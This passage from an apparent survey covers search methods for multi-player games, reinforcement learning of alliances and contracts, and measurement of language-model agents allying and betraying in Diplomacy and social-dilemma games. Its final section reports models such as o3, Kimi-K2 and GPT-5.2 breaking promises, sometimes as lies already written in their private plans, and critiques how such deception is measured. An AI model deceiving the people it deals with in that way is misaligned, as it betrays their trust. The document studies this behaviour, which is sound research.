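- If someone else leads by at least a margin *T*o, it chooses the move that leaves the leader with the lowest score, while assuming that all the other players maximise their own.
- Otherwise, it uses maxⁿ.

Suppose both margins in MP-Mix are 10. If the scores are 40, 25 and 20, the leader expects a joint attack, and the other two attack the leader. If the scores are 40, 35 and 10, all three use maxⁿ. Zuckerman and colleagues argue that the two players in front will weaken each other, which gives the third time to catch up. This reasoning fails if those two are allies, because MP-Mix uses only the gap between their scores.

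Zuckerman and colleagues first tested MP-Mix in Hearts tournaments, where the player with the fewest penalty points wins. Each program in the table played 500 tournaments against three maxⁿ programs, so a program as good as its opponents would win 25% of its tournaments.

| Program in the fourth seat | Tournaments won |
|---|---|
| MP-Mix with both special rules | just over 32% |
| MP-Mix that only defends a lead | 28% |
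| Maxⁿ | about 23% |
| Paranoid search | just over 20% |
| MP-Mix that only attacks leaders | 16% |

The program that only attacked did worst because it weakened its own position while the two bystanders advanced. Attacking seems to have helped the program that also defended its leads, but with 500 tournaments each, the gap between 32% and 28% could easily be due to chance. A separate series of 1,200 tournaments with randomly chosen players supports the defensive rule. MP-Mix without the attack rule won 43% of the tournaments it entered, compared with 38% for maxⁿ and 34% for paranoid search.

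The advantage was larger in Risk. In six-player games with two programs of each type, the MP-Mix pair won 43% of games at its best defensive margin, compared with 30% for the paranoid pair and 27% for the maxⁿ pair. These MP-Mix programs never attacked leaders. In another 750 games, one MP-Mix program with both rules played against maxⁿ, paranoid search and three programs written specially for Risk. It won 27% of the games, while the best of the three Risk programs won 20%.

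Zuckerman and colleagues think MP-Mix works better when players have more power to affect one another. They estimated that a player's choice of move could change an opponent's estimated score in about 35% of positions in Hearts and 85% in Risk. Two games are too few to establish this pattern. None of their tests put two programs with the attack rule at the same table, where they could have attacked a leader together.

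### A larger comparison

*Study and Improvement of Search Algorithms in Multi-Player Perfect-Information Games* (Cohen-Solal, 2026) compares these search methods, except MP-Mix, on eight board games for three or four players. Each method controlled one player against maxⁿ programs controlling the others, with ten seconds per move, and played 2,700 or 3,600 matches per game. Neural networks trained through self-play supplied the evaluation functions. A win scored 100, a draw 0 and a loss −100, so in a game without draws, a player no better than the others would average −33 with three players and −50 with four.

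| Method | Average over eight games | Blokus | Quadrothello |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe unbounded maxⁿ | −16.5 | −45 | −12 |
| BRS+ | −32.6 | −42 | −81 |
| Maxⁿ | −32.7 | −47 | −48 |
| Paranoid search | −33.5 | −37 | −81 |

Cohen-Solal's own method, safe unbounded maxⁿ, makes the same assumption about opponents as maxⁿ but searches by repeatedly extending whichever line of play currently looks best. It then plays the move it selected most often during the search. This change improved the average far more than switching between the three older methods, whose averages were almost equal.

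The averages combine games with very different results. Paranoid search was the best method in Blokus, where players compete for space on a shared board. In Quadrothello, a four-player version of Othello, it scored −81, which means it won only about one game in ten. This may be because each player shares no squares with one opponent, so a paranoid program prepares for attacks that this opponent can hardly make.

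With only one second per move, maxⁿ averaged −33.1, while BRS+ fell to −37.4 and paranoid search to −38.0. Cohen-Solal suggests that pruning had less chance to make up for a wrong assumption in the shorter searches. Maxⁿ assumes that each player pursues its own score, which was true in these tests because every opponent was a maxⁿ program. The results therefore measure how well each method plays against independent opponents and do not show which is safest against a coalition.

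### Pluribus

Poker programs face the same problem, but with hidden cards. In 2019, Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's program Pluribus beat leading professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. It had learned by playing against copies of itself, with each copy trying to increase only its own winnings. During a hand, it looked ahead and allowed for several ways each opponent might continue, but it treated the opponents as separate players and did not prepare for two of them sharing a plan.

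Assuming that players won't collude is reasonable in poker, where the rules forbid it. But the matches did not test Pluribus against a team of colluders, so its winnings don't show how much such a team could win from it.

A program playing as Player 3 in Nash and Shapley's poker game, for example, could win for thousands of hands and then lose most of its profit when the other two players formed a pact. It might do even worse if it kept playing its equilibrium strategy instead of switching to the best defence against the pact.

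Researchers could measure this weakness by freezing the program's strategy and training two or more opponents to maximise their joint winnings against it. They would then compare the program's results against these opponents with its results against opponents trained separately. A large loss would prove that the program is vulnerable, but a small one might only mean that training failed to find the best attack.

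### Choosing an assumption

| Assumption | Where it suits | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone plays for themselves (maxⁿ) | Opponents cannot make deals or gain little by hurting others | Opponents accept a loss to stop the program, or have no reason to prefer one outcome |
| Everyone unites against the program (paranoid search) | The program is far ahead, or has to limit its worst result | It plays too defensively, or every move looks lost |
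| Only the most harmful opponent replies (best-reply search) | Board games with many moves, where skipping a turn changes little | It misses joint attacks and produces illegal positions, especially in card games |
| Opponents' aims depend on the lead (MP-Mix) | One player wins, the lead is easy to measure, and players can hurt the leader | It misjudges who is ahead, or attacks alone and helps the bystanders |
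| Known allies act as one player | Teams are fixed | An ally changes sides |

A designer who is unsure whether the opponents will unite can run maxⁿ and paranoid search on the same positions. The program needs an estimate of how likely they are to unite only when the two searches choose different moves, and that estimate could come from records of earlier games with similar players. The designer should also test the finished program against opponents who cooperate, since a high win rate against independent opponents is little evidence of how well it would do against a coalition.

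None of these methods is enough for Diplomacy, because a program that only forecasts what others will do cannot propose an alliance or give anyone a reason to keep one.

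## Training agents to make and keep alliances

A program can also learn when to ally through reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries different actions and gradually favors those that earn it more reward. Several agents rewarded only for winning usually don't discover alliances by themselves, even though self-play has produced very strong programs for Go and poker in this way. Hughes and colleagues gave the first precise account of why, and tested contracts as a remedy.

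### The alliance dilemma

Their definition starts from a game in which two players can each cooperate or defect. Each gets *R* if both cooperate and *P* if both defect. If only one cooperates, the defector gets *T* and the cooperator gets *S*. The game is a social dilemma if it meets three conditions:

- *R* > *P*, so both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.
- *R* > *S*, so a cooperator wants the other player to cooperate too.
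- *T* > *R* (greed) or *P* > *S* (fear), so at least one motive pulls each player towards defecting.

The dilemma is strict if 2*R* > *T* + *S* also holds, which means the players do better by always cooperating than by taking turns exploiting each other.

An alliance dilemma arises when a third player's fixed strategy leaves the other two in a social dilemma. Suppose the third player always chooses 0. In Matching, where the odd player gets nothing and the other two get half each, the allies cooperate by both choosing 1. In Odd One Out, where the odd player wins the prize, an ally cooperates by choosing 0, which gives the other a chance to win by choosing 1.

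| | Matching | Odd One Out |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate (*R*) | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Both defect (*P*) | 1/3 | 0 |
| Defects against a cooperator (*T*) | 1/2 | 1 |
| Cooperates with a defector (*S*) | 0 | 0 |

The dilemma in Matching is strict. It comes from fear, because an ally who chooses 1 alone gets nothing. The dilemma in Odd One Out comes from greed, and it is not strict because the allies could average 1/2 each by taking turns to win.

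Hughes and colleagues generated 1,000 three-player games with two actions to see how common such dilemmas are. The three players share the prize if they all choose the same action. Otherwise, the player who chose differently gets a random fraction of it, *p* for choosing 1 or *q* for choosing 0, and the other two split the rest. The researchers tried eleven strategies for the third player in each game and found that 54% of the games contained an alliance dilemma, "with 12% of these being strict".

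The 12% figure fits only as a share of all 1,000 games, although the wording suggests a share of the games with dilemmas. The inequalities imply that a game contains an alliance dilemma when *p* and *q* are both above 1/3 or both below it, and that the dilemma is strict only when both are below. If *p* and *q* are equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, then 5/9 of all games (56%) should contain a dilemma and 1/9 (11%) a strict one, so about one dilemma in five is strict. These proportions depend on how the researchers drew the payoffs, so they don't show how common alliance dilemmas are in the games people play.

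### Why independent learners fail

Independent learners each adjust their behaviour to earn more against what the others currently do. In Matching, if an agent's potential ally chooses 1 with probability *r*, the agent earns *r*/2 by choosing 1 and *r*/2 + (1 − *r*)/3 by choosing 0. It therefore moves towards 0 unless the ally is certain to choose 1. This makes choosing 1 less attractive to the ally, which also moves towards 0. Both end up earning 1/3 instead of the 1/2 they could have earned by both choosing 1. Hughes and colleagues found that this happened from every starting point except the alliance itself.

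In Odd One Out, when the third player always chooses 0 and the other agent chooses 0 with probability *r*, an agent earns *r* by choosing 1 and only *r*/3 by choosing 0. Both agents learn to choose 1, so the third player takes the whole prize. Each agent would average 3/8 if both chose 0 three quarters of the time.

Small differences in starting point or learning speed can change how the agents' strategies develop. Once one agent almost always chooses 1, the other earns close to nothing from either action, so it has little to learn from. If the slower agent still sometimes chooses 0, the faster one collects the prize each time.

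The problem remains if the third player learns too. In Hughes and colleagues' analysis of Odd One Out, two of the three learners end up making the same choice and the third wins. The two losers would gain by coordinating, but neither accounts for how its choices affect what the other learns.

### The Gifting game

Hughes and colleagues designed the Gifting game to test whether agents do better when they move in turn and can return favours. Three players each start with five chips of their own colour. On each turn, a player must give one of these chips to an opponent or discard it. The game ends after 15 turns, when nobody has any of their own chips left. The player who has received the most chips wins, and players who tie for first share the prize.

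If everyone always discards, all three finish with no chips and get 1/3 each. This is an equilibrium, because giving away a chip only helps an opponent. But two players who swap chips can beat the third and get 1/2 each.

Suppose two players agree to swap a single chip while everything else goes to the discard pile. After the first gives a chip, the second can win the whole prize by discarding instead of giving one back. The payoffs are *R* = 1/2 for mutual cooperation, *P* = 1/3 for mutual defection, *T* = 1 for defecting against a cooperator and *S* = 0 for cooperating with a defector, so both greed and fear discourage the swap.

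In ten training runs, three independent learners quickly stopped giving chips and settled on the three-way draw. The researchers then replaced one of them with a program that copied the first learner's actions. The first learner learned that its gifts were returned, and the pair reached a two-way draw. The excluded player at first learned to discard, but once it could no longer affect its own reward, it acted roughly at random.

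Through reinforcement learning, an agent could therefore learn the value of an alliance with a partner that already returned favours, but agents that all started out behaving randomly could not learn to return favours themselves.

### Binding contracts

Hughes and colleagues' first remedy was to let the agents sign contracts. At each step, a player can offer a contract that names a partner, the action it wants from that partner and the action it promises in return. If two players make matching offers, the environment allows each of them only the promised action, so neither can break the deal. Each agent has to learn how to play and which contracts to offer, and its only reward is still its share of the prize.

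When two agents could sign contracts and the third could not, the two learned to trade chips and consistently shared the prize, while the third got nothing. The third agent used the same learning method as the others but lost because it could not make a credible promise.

When all three players could sign contracts, any two could exclude the third. They signed more contracts and discarded fewer chips as training went on, but their rewards kept fluctuating as they competed for partners. We would expect this in a game with an empty core, since an excluded player can always offer one of the allies a better deal.

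In 50 games after training, players who signed more contracts also finished with more chips. This correlation is weak evidence that contracts help a player win, because a gifting contract forces the partner to hand over a chip. The experiment in which one agent could not sign contracts is stronger evidence.

### Contracts with a penalty

Blocking an agent's actions is a drastic way to enforce a promise, so the researchers also tested contracts that agents could break. An agent that signed one had six steps to take the promised action and lost 1 point if it didn't. This penalty was as large as the whole prize, so an agent could never gain by breaking a contract.

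At first, agents learned not to sign anything, because they could not yet play well enough to keep their promises. If each turn counts as one step, a player has two chances to take the promised action. An untrained agent that chooses at random among its three options (discarding, or giving to either opponent) misses both chances with probability 4/9. It therefore loses an average of 0.44 points by signing, more than the 1/3 it would earn from a three-way draw.

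The researchers solved this by sometimes forcing the agents to sign. During training, the contract system repeatedly picked a random contract between two agents that had none, and made each propose it with probability at least one half. The agents could then learn to keep contracts before learning whether to sign them. They first signed contracts to discard together, which were easy to keep but gained them nothing. Later they found contracts to exchange gifts, and two agents shared the prize while the third got nothing. The agents still did this in test games without forced signing.

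Agents gave fewer gifts than they had under binding contracts, probably because their partners did not always keep their word. In both experiments, the agents learned to use an enforcement system the researchers had built. Gifting also allows two allies to win together, so the agents never had to decide when to turn on each other.

### Negotiating in Diplomacy

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, studied agreements in a much larger game. Their agents had first learned no-press Diplomacy by imitating human games and then through reinforcement learning, and could suggest good moves and estimate each player's chance of winning. The researchers then stopped training the agents and added programs for negotiating with one other player at a time about the coming turn.

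In the simpler of two systems, players can only offer each other peace. Under a peace contract, neither player may enter a province the other occupies, enter or hold a supply centre the other owns, or help anyone else do so. An agent simulates the next turn with and without the contract, and proposes peace if the contract raises its estimated chance of winning. The contract takes effect if both players propose it.

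In the other system, a contract specifies every move that both players will make. Each agent proposes one contract to every other player, then chooses one of the contracts it has proposed or received. Two players have a deal if they choose the same contract. Diplomacy has at least 10²¹ possible combinations of moves per turn, so the agents can compare only a small sample of contracts.

They rank these contracts using the Nash bargaining solution, which multiplies the two players' gains over what each would get without the deal. Suppose two players would have 15% and 10% chances of winning without a deal. A contract that gives them 20% and 11% scores 5 × 1 = 5, while one that gives them 18% and 13% scores 3 × 3 = 9, so they prefer the second. If the second player could get 12% by dealing with someone else, that player would reject the first contract, and the second would score only 3 × 1 =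 3. The agents therefore simulate the bargaining between the other players to estimate what each could get elsewhere.

Kramár and colleagues ran 10,000 games for each mix of negotiating and silent agents. Negotiators using peace contracts won up to 1.56 times as often as silent agents, and those agreeing on fully specified moves won up to 2.49 times as often. The negotiators' advantage grew as more of the seven players could negotiate.

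Much of this advantage comes from excluding the silent players. If six negotiators each win 2.49 times as often as one silent player, and every game has a winner, each negotiator wins about 15.6% of games and the silent player wins 6.3%. Seven equal players would each win 14.3%, so in this case negotiation adds little to each negotiator's chance of winning, but the silent player loses more than half of its chance.

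### Broken agreements and sanctions

The negotiators described so far could not break their contracts. Agreements in Diplomacy aren't binding, so the researchers then let some agents break theirs. A Simple Deviator signs contracts and then ignores them. A Conditional Deviator assumes its partner will keep the contract, looks for its own best move in response, and breaks the contract whenever it expects to gain by doing so. Even Simple Deviators beat agents that always kept their contracts, and Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often as those agents. A fully specified contract is especially useful to a deviator because it reveals every move the partner intends to make.

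Kramár and colleagues tested two defences. In the milder one, an agent refuses all further deals with a player who has broken a contract with it. This defence greatly reduced the Conditional Deviators' advantage and sometimes eliminated it.

The stronger defence was to punish the deviator for the rest of the game. A Sanctioning Agent chooses the move with the highest value of

its own chance of winning − *α* × the deviator's chance of winning

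with *α* set to 1. Suppose one move leaves the Sanctioning Agent with a 16% chance and the deviator with 20%, while another leaves them with 14% and 15%. The second move scores −1 instead of −4, so the agent gives up two points of its own chance to take five from the deviator. The other five players gain those seven points between them without paying anything. Punishment therefore creates the same temptation to free-ride as stopping a leader.

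When most players were Sanctioning Agents, Conditional Deviators won less often than the Sanctioning Agents did. But Conditional Deviators break contracts for even a slight gain, which provokes punishment early. The researchers therefore designed a Learned Deviator, which keeps its contracts until breaking one would gain enough and retaliation is unlikely to do it much harm. It treats this risk as low if its partners are all weak, or if one partner is so dominant that that partner would probably attack it anyway. The researchers tried different thresholds for the gain and the risk in games against six Sanctioning Agents, with over 40,000 games for each pair of thresholds. The table shows the results for the best thresholds.

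| | Peace contracts | Fully specified moves |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate compared with a Sanctioning Agent | 1.7% higher | 1.0% higher |
| Contracts kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of the betrayal | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a betrayal | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Games won after a betrayal | 53.1% | 52.6% |

Sanctions almost eliminated the reward for betrayal, and the remaining advantage may be due to chance. If each game is a simple win or loss, the margin of error on 40,000 games is nearly 3% either way. The researchers also picked the best of several pairs of thresholds.

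The share of contracts the Learned Deviator kept makes it look less harmful than it was. Players sign many contracts in a long game, so a player can keep nearly all of them and still betray an ally at the decisive moment, as expert human players often do. The Learned Deviator won just over half of the games in which it broke a contract, but betrayal may not have caused those wins, because the agent waited for favourable positions before deviating.

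Kramár and colleagues programmed the agents to punish, rather than having them learn it. They also found that a population of Sanctioning Agents is not completely stable. An agent can gain slightly by breaking contracts, and when many others do so, it can gain by no longer harming its own position to punish them. They suggest that playing repeatedly against the same opponents, or keeping records of players' reputations, might make cooperation last.

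The contracts also cover only one turn and two players. The agents cannot discuss a plan for the next several turns, unlike Cicero, a Diplomacy program from the same year that negotiates with people in ordinary language. Two agents may renew a peace contract for most of a game, but they decide each time whether it still benefits them.

### Reinforcement learning on So Long Sucker

So Long Sucker seems a natural next test, because it has a single winner and players can seldom win without help. Sharan trained agents on a simplified version in which players cannot negotiate. A player who runs out of chips is eliminated, so nobody can save an ally by giving them a captured chip. Players can still help one another by passing the turn or setting up a capture.

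The experiment compared three versions of deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the future reward from each possible action. All four players used the same network and learned from the same record of past moves over 10,000 games. The best version earned an average reward of 108 per game and the other two earned 103 and 102, out of a maximum of about 200. Agents that moved at random averaged −9.

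These rewards measure whether the agents followed the rules. An agent lost 5 points for an illegal move and gained 5 for a legal one early in the game, or fewer later. Sharan describes a prize for the last survivor, but the reward formula has no term for winning. The trained agents still made some illegal moves, even though the program was supposed to block them.

Sharan reports no win rates or measures of cooperation. A win rate from self-play would have meant little, since four copies of one network each win a quarter of their games on average. A better test would reward agents only for surviving to the end, and compare how often two of them help each other with how often separately trained agents do. The researchers could then restore negotiation and see whether it changes who wins.

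### Alliances without enforced contracts

In Gifting, an agent learned to cooperate when its partner copied its moves. In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Baker (2020) looked for a way to get similarly responsive behaviour when all the agents start untrained. In each training game, the agents receive random shares of one another's rewards, so only some have a reason to help each other. Each agent gets only a rough indication of who shares with whom, and some get better information than others. An agent that does not know whether another has a reason to help it must judge from the other's behaviour.

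Baker then tested the agents with no reward sharing and no uncertainty, so each played only for itself. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents trained in the ordinary way always defected. Those trained with uncertain sharing cooperated with each other, and defected more against a program that always defected than against one that always cooperated. Agents never learned this reciprocity when teammates shared their rewards equally during training and every agent knew who shared with whom.

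In a three-player version, the agents usually took into account how a new partner had treated someone else, but they less reliably remembered which of two partners had earned their trust over several rounds. Baker also reports that the method led agents to form teams. But mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma gives both players more than mutual defection does, without harming anyone else. In a game with a fixed prize, agents also have to agree on whom to exclude.

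Another approach is to have agents consider how their actions will change what others learn. The best-known example is LOLA, which Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), LOLA's inventors were surprised when its agents rediscovered tit-for-tat in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A tit-for-tat player cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, much like the copying partner in Gifting.

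LOLA needs an explicit model of the other agent. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports that such a model may not be necessary. The researchers trained sequence models, the type of neural network behind language models, against many different partners. The models learned to infer during a game how their partner was playing and to respond accordingly. The researchers conclude that ordinary reinforcement learning with varied partners could produce cooperation on a larger scale. They studied cooperation among self-interested agents in general, so their result does not show whether two such agents would unite against a third for a prize that only one can win.

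Some recent work still relies on enforcement. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), each agent proposes its own next action, sees what the others propose, and decides whether to commit to the combined plan. If everyone commits, the environment makes them carry it out. If anyone refuses, all can act as they like. Agents earned higher rewards with this method than with several earlier ones in games where everyone could gain from cooperating. But the method cannot produce an alliance against a player who has a vote, because when the prize is fixed, a plan that helps two players hurts the third, who will refuse to commit.

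An alliance may need no promises if one immediate act helps both allies. *Forming Alliances in the Fog of War* (Hakobyan, Shah and Marden, 2026) analyses two players who compete against the same opponent in separate sets of contests. One player can sometimes gain by giving part of its budget to the other, since the opponent may respond by moving resources away from the giver. The paper proves that for any level of uncertainty about the budgets, there are games in which such a transfer is sure to help both players. These allies do not compete with each other for the same prize, however, so the giver does not have to worry that the other player will later use the transferred budget against it.

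### Open problems

In 2020, Hughes and colleagues called it an open problem for agents to learn to form lasting, adaptable alliances without human data. Later work solves parts of this problem, mostly in games where cooperation creates extra value or with rules that the designers supply.

Choosing a partner remains difficult. Three identical agents that would all benefit from a two-player pact have no obvious way to decide which two will make it. With seven players, as in Diplomacy, there are 21 possible pairs and 98 larger groups that leave out at least one player. Contracts between two players cannot directly unite three players against a leader.

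Agents also need a reason to punish traitors. Kramár and colleagues programmed their Sanctioning Agents to do this, but further training might remove the behavior if punishing hurts an agent's results more than it helps. Researchers could test this by letting Sanctioning Agents keep learning and measuring whether they still punish traitors and whether other agents still keep their promises.

Agents must also learn when to leave an alliance, because an agent that never betrays its ally may help that ally win instead, and one that betrays too readily will find no partners. Gifting avoids this problem by letting allies share first place, and the Learned Deviator solved it with two hand-designed measures of gain and risk.

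Agents trained together may develop habits that work only among themselves. Separately trained agents may not recognise the same signals or agree on what counts as a betrayal. Training with varied partners may help. A convincing test would put the trained agents in games with unfamiliar players, some loyal and some treacherous, with no outside enforcement. The agents would have to win more often than equally skilled agents that never form alliances, even when their opponents can adapt.

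## Measuring how language-model agents ally and betray

A language model can play a negotiation game without special training. A program called a harness describes the position to each model in text, passes messages between the players and turns the models' replies into moves. The experimenter then has a record of everything the players promised and did. But a broken promise may be a planned betrayal, a change of mind, a lapse of memory or a mistake about the rules.

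### A harness for Diplomacy

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presents a harness for full-press Diplomacy. It works with ordinary language models, including some small enough to run on a home computer, whereas Cicero needed training on human games. Before each set of orders, the models send one another private or public messages. Each model also keeps a private diary and rates its relationship with every other power on a five-point scale from enemy (−2) to ally (+2).

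In the main test, the model being tested always plays France, and a small model called Devstral-Small plays the other six powers. The seven powers have different starting positions, so giving every model the same country stops one from doing well just because it drew a good one. Using the same opponents makes the models' scores comparable, but only as measures of how well each plays against Devstral-Small. Each model plays 20 games with three rounds of messages per turn, and a game stops in game year 1925 if nobody has won.

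A model's score is the year it reached, plus the supply centres it held, plus one point for each year left if it won. The published scores make sense if years count from 1900. A model that survives to 1925 with 10 centres then scores 25 + 10 = 35, and one that wins in 1915 with 18 centres scores 25 + 18 + 10 = 53. OpenAI's o3 averaged 41.2, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2 averaged 40.6, and the weakest model averaged 29.4.

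Survival alone is worth 25 points, although the researchers had told the models that only controlling 18 centres mattered. A model that follows its instructions and risks everything on a late betrayal can therefore score worse than one that plays safe. Anyone studying betrayal in a contest with one winner should report wins separately from scores.

Twenty games are too few to detect small differences. If a model wins half of them, the 95% margin of error is about 22 percentage points either way. An experimenter who wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise in win rate from 25% to 35% needs about 330 games with each version of an agent. Experimenters can also replay one important turn many times. Duffy and colleagues replayed single turns between 30 and 120 times, using about 1/80 of the text that the same number of full games would need.

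Prompts can matter as much as the choice of model. Playing as France, Devstral-Small won 3 of 10 games with the basic prompt and 9 of 10 with a prompt that demanded constant attacks. The online publication Every reports that GPT-5 also improved sharply with an aggressive prompt. A measured tendency to attack or betray therefore reflects both the model and the prompt.

### Counting broken promises

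Duffy and colleagues counted promises in eight games for each of four models, using GPT-4o as an automatic judge. GPT-4o first picked out the promises in France's messages and sorted them into four types. It then compared each promise with France's next orders to determine whether France had kept it.

The average share of broken promises ranged from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi-K2. The table shows the rate for each type of promise. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's figures. The first of them uses each model's actual mix of promises, and the second assumes equal numbers of all four types.

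| Model | Neutrality | Defence | Joint attack | Support | Actual mix | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.4% | 18.9% | 59.8% | 65.8% | 34% | 39% |
| Qwen3 | 25.3% | 34.1% | 62.3% | 74.4% | 44% | 49% |
| Mistral-Small | 23.2% | 28.7% | 78.1% | 76.0% | 46% | 52% |
| Kimi-K2 | 29.9% | 49.3% | 61.6% | 71.8% | 51% | 53% |

Kimi-K2 looks less reliable than Mistral-Small at keeping promises overall, but most of the gap disappears when the two are compared on the same mix of promise types. Nearly half of Kimi-K2's promises were offers of joint attack, which every model usually broke, while only 5% of Mistral-Small's were. A model's overall rate of keeping promises therefore partly reflects which kinds of promises it made.

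All four models broke about 60 to 78% of their promises of support or joint attack. Duffy and colleagues suggest that models break the promises that would most restrict their freedom, but these promises are also the hardest to carry out. A model can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, whereas support requires an order that exactly matches an ally's move. The harness listed each model's possible moves but left it to work out how to support another power's units, and 6 to 14% of the models' orders were invalid.

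The judge's instructions may also have inflated the count. They classed suggestions beginning with "Let's" or "We should" as promises and did not require the judge to check whether the other player had agreed. If France proposes a joint attack, Germany refuses, and France stays at home, the judge could record a broken promise. The same could happen if France promises help on a condition that Germany never meets.

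The count misses other betrayals because the judge looks only at the next set of orders. In one game, Kimi-K2, playing France, demanded in autumn 1906 that Italy withdraw two armies and accept a French army in Tuscany, next to Rome. In return, it promised peace and offered to discuss a demilitarised zone in the Alps. Italy complied. France invaded in spring 1908, three turns after the deal, and planned to use the army in Tuscany to take Rome. The judge could mark the promise of peace as kept after the next orders and miss the later invasion, which the researchers chose as an example of betrayal.

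Experimenters can avoid some of these errors by recording the exact promise, who accepted it, any conditions and when it expires. They should also separate explicit promises from hints. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) makes this distinction in a game where agents decide how many of 20 tokens to contribute. Qwen made 143 explicit promises and broke 19 (13.3%). Grok sent 657 messages that only implied cooperation, so its rate of broken promises would depend heavily on whether the judge counted hints as promises.

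### Checking the judge

To check the judge, Duffy and colleagues ran GPT-4o on 50 messages at three temperatures, settings that control how random its answers are. The runs agreed 84% of the time, but some of this agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The paper reports a kappa of 0.5, meaning the runs achieved only half of the agreement possible beyond chance. They agreed on 84% of messages, which implies that chance agreement was 68%, since (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. Chance agreement is this high when, for example, there are two possible answers and each run gives the more common one to 80% of messages. The runs also used the same model, so they could agree on the same mistake. A better check would compare the judge with people who know the rules and can see which orders were legal.

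Even a small error rate can distort the results. Suppose the judge misclassifies 10% of kept promises as broken and 10% of broken promises as kept. If the true share of broken promises is *r*, the measured share is

0.1 × (1 − *r*) + 0.9 × *r* = 0.1 + 0.8*r*

A measured rate of 35.2% then corresponds to a true rate of 31.5%, and 51.2% corresponds to 51.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's 10.4% for neutrality promises would be almost entirely error. An experimenter can estimate the two error rates from a hand-checked sample, preferably for each type of promise, and use them to correct the totals.

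A program can check some promises without using a language model. If players write a promised move in the game's own notation, the program can compare it with the order they submit. Votes are just as easy to check. In the Elimination Game, a Survivor-style benchmark documented on Ecosyste.ms, language models talk in public and in private and vote one another out, and then a jury chooses between the last two. The game records who voted against whom, but an experimenter still has to identify the promises in the messages.

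### Planned, forgotten and impossible promises

To call a broken promise a planned betrayal, an experimenter needs evidence of what the agent intended when it made the promise.

| Kind of broken promise | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Planned betrayal | The private plan made before the promise already names a different action, which the agent then takes |
| Change of mind | The plan and the promise match, but the agent knowingly chooses another legal action later |
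| Forgotten promise | The agent's notes omit the promise, and it usually keeps the promise when reminded |
| Impossible promise | The promised action was illegal, or the position changed so that the agent could no longer take it |

Duffy and colleagues' harness already collects some of this evidence. After the talks, it prompts each model to write down the moves it has agreed to and whether it intends to make them. The judge can label a broken promise as opportunistic, strategic, chaotic or made under pressure, but it has no label for a promise that was forgotten or impossible to keep. A model could plausibly forget a promise, because the researchers warned the models that they would not see the full negotiation log when choosing orders and had to rely on their own summaries.

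An experimenter could test whether the model forgot a promise by replaying the turn with and without a reminder. The reminder should be neutral, because urging the model to be honest might change its intentions. To identify promises the model could not keep, the experimenter can check whether the promised order was legal and whether the model tried to submit it. If the model submits the order and an enemy blocks it, the model has not broken its promise.

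In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated planned from unplanned deviations from announced actions in six standard games. In each round, five agents privately wrote down what they intended to do and what they would announce. They then made their announcements one after another, read everyone else's and chose their actions. Each setting had 20 trials of ten rounds. The researchers counted a deviation as planned if the agent's private plan differed from its announcement and the agent followed the plan.

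The formula printed in the paper omits the last condition, that the action match the plan, and checks only that the announcement differed from both. This matters when there are more than two actions. The formula would count an agent that plans to contribute 1 token, announces 5 and gives 3 as having planned the deviation, but the written definition would not. Anyone reusing the method should add the missing condition.

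No model was consistently honest or dishonest across games. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of its announcements in the Diner's Dilemma, where players split a restaurant bill equally and each is tempted to order an expensive meal, but 15.3% in another game. Claude Opus 4.6's rate ranged from 0% to 61.9%, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 10.2% to 98.6%. In the settings with the most broken announcements, over 90% of the deviations already appeared in the models' private plans.

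The Volunteer's Dilemma, which can also arise when players need to stop a leader, was an exception. GPT-5.2 deviated from 10% of its announcements in the first round and 33 to 38% by the fifth, but only 4.5% of these deviations appeared in its private plans. It may have changed its choice after reading the other announcements. An experimenter who saw only announcements and actions could not tell such a change from a planned lie.

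A broken announcement can also leave everyone better off. In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama and GPT-5.2 agents both broke nearly all their announcements. The Llama agents usually announced that they would order expensive meals, then ordered cheap ones. They earned 2.99 points each, almost the 3.00 available if everyone orders cheaply, while the GPT-5.2 agents ordered expensive meals and earned 2.00. To identify harmful betrayals, an experimenter therefore has to compare each player's payoff with what that player would have earned if the agent had kept its word.

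These plans may not reveal the process that produced an action, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge. An agent can also break a promise without mentioning it. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), an earlier study by the same lead researchers, tested nine models. Agents departed from announced actions in about 56.6% of cases, and most models did so without writing anything to indicate that they knew they were breaking a promise. But the researchers had assigned the announcements, so the agents may not have regarded them as their own commitments.

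### Playing with and without talk

An experimenter can measure the effect of talk by silencing every player, which shows how the game changes without negotiation. Silencing only one player also measures the disadvantage of being left out while others make deals.

Duffy and colleagues prevented all players from talking in a second set of games with o3 and Kimi-K2. When players could talk, o3 scored 0.65 points more than Kimi-K2, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.79). Without talk, it scored 3.1 points more (p = 0.021). The researchers suggest that good relationships had made o3 reluctant to take territory from its allies.

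o3's lead differed by 2.45 points between games with talk and games without, but a difference this large could easily happen by chance. The two p-values imply standard errors of about 2.4 points with talk and 1.3 without, so the standard error of the difference is about 2.8 points. To test the explanation, the experimenters would need more games and a count of how often o3 passed up a profitable attack on an ally.

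In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) silenced one player in a four-player game modelled on Risk. The first player to conquer the two regions in their secret objective wins. Players see only nearby territories, make private deals that nobody enforces, and can send troops to help one another. The agents used six models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Grok 4.1.

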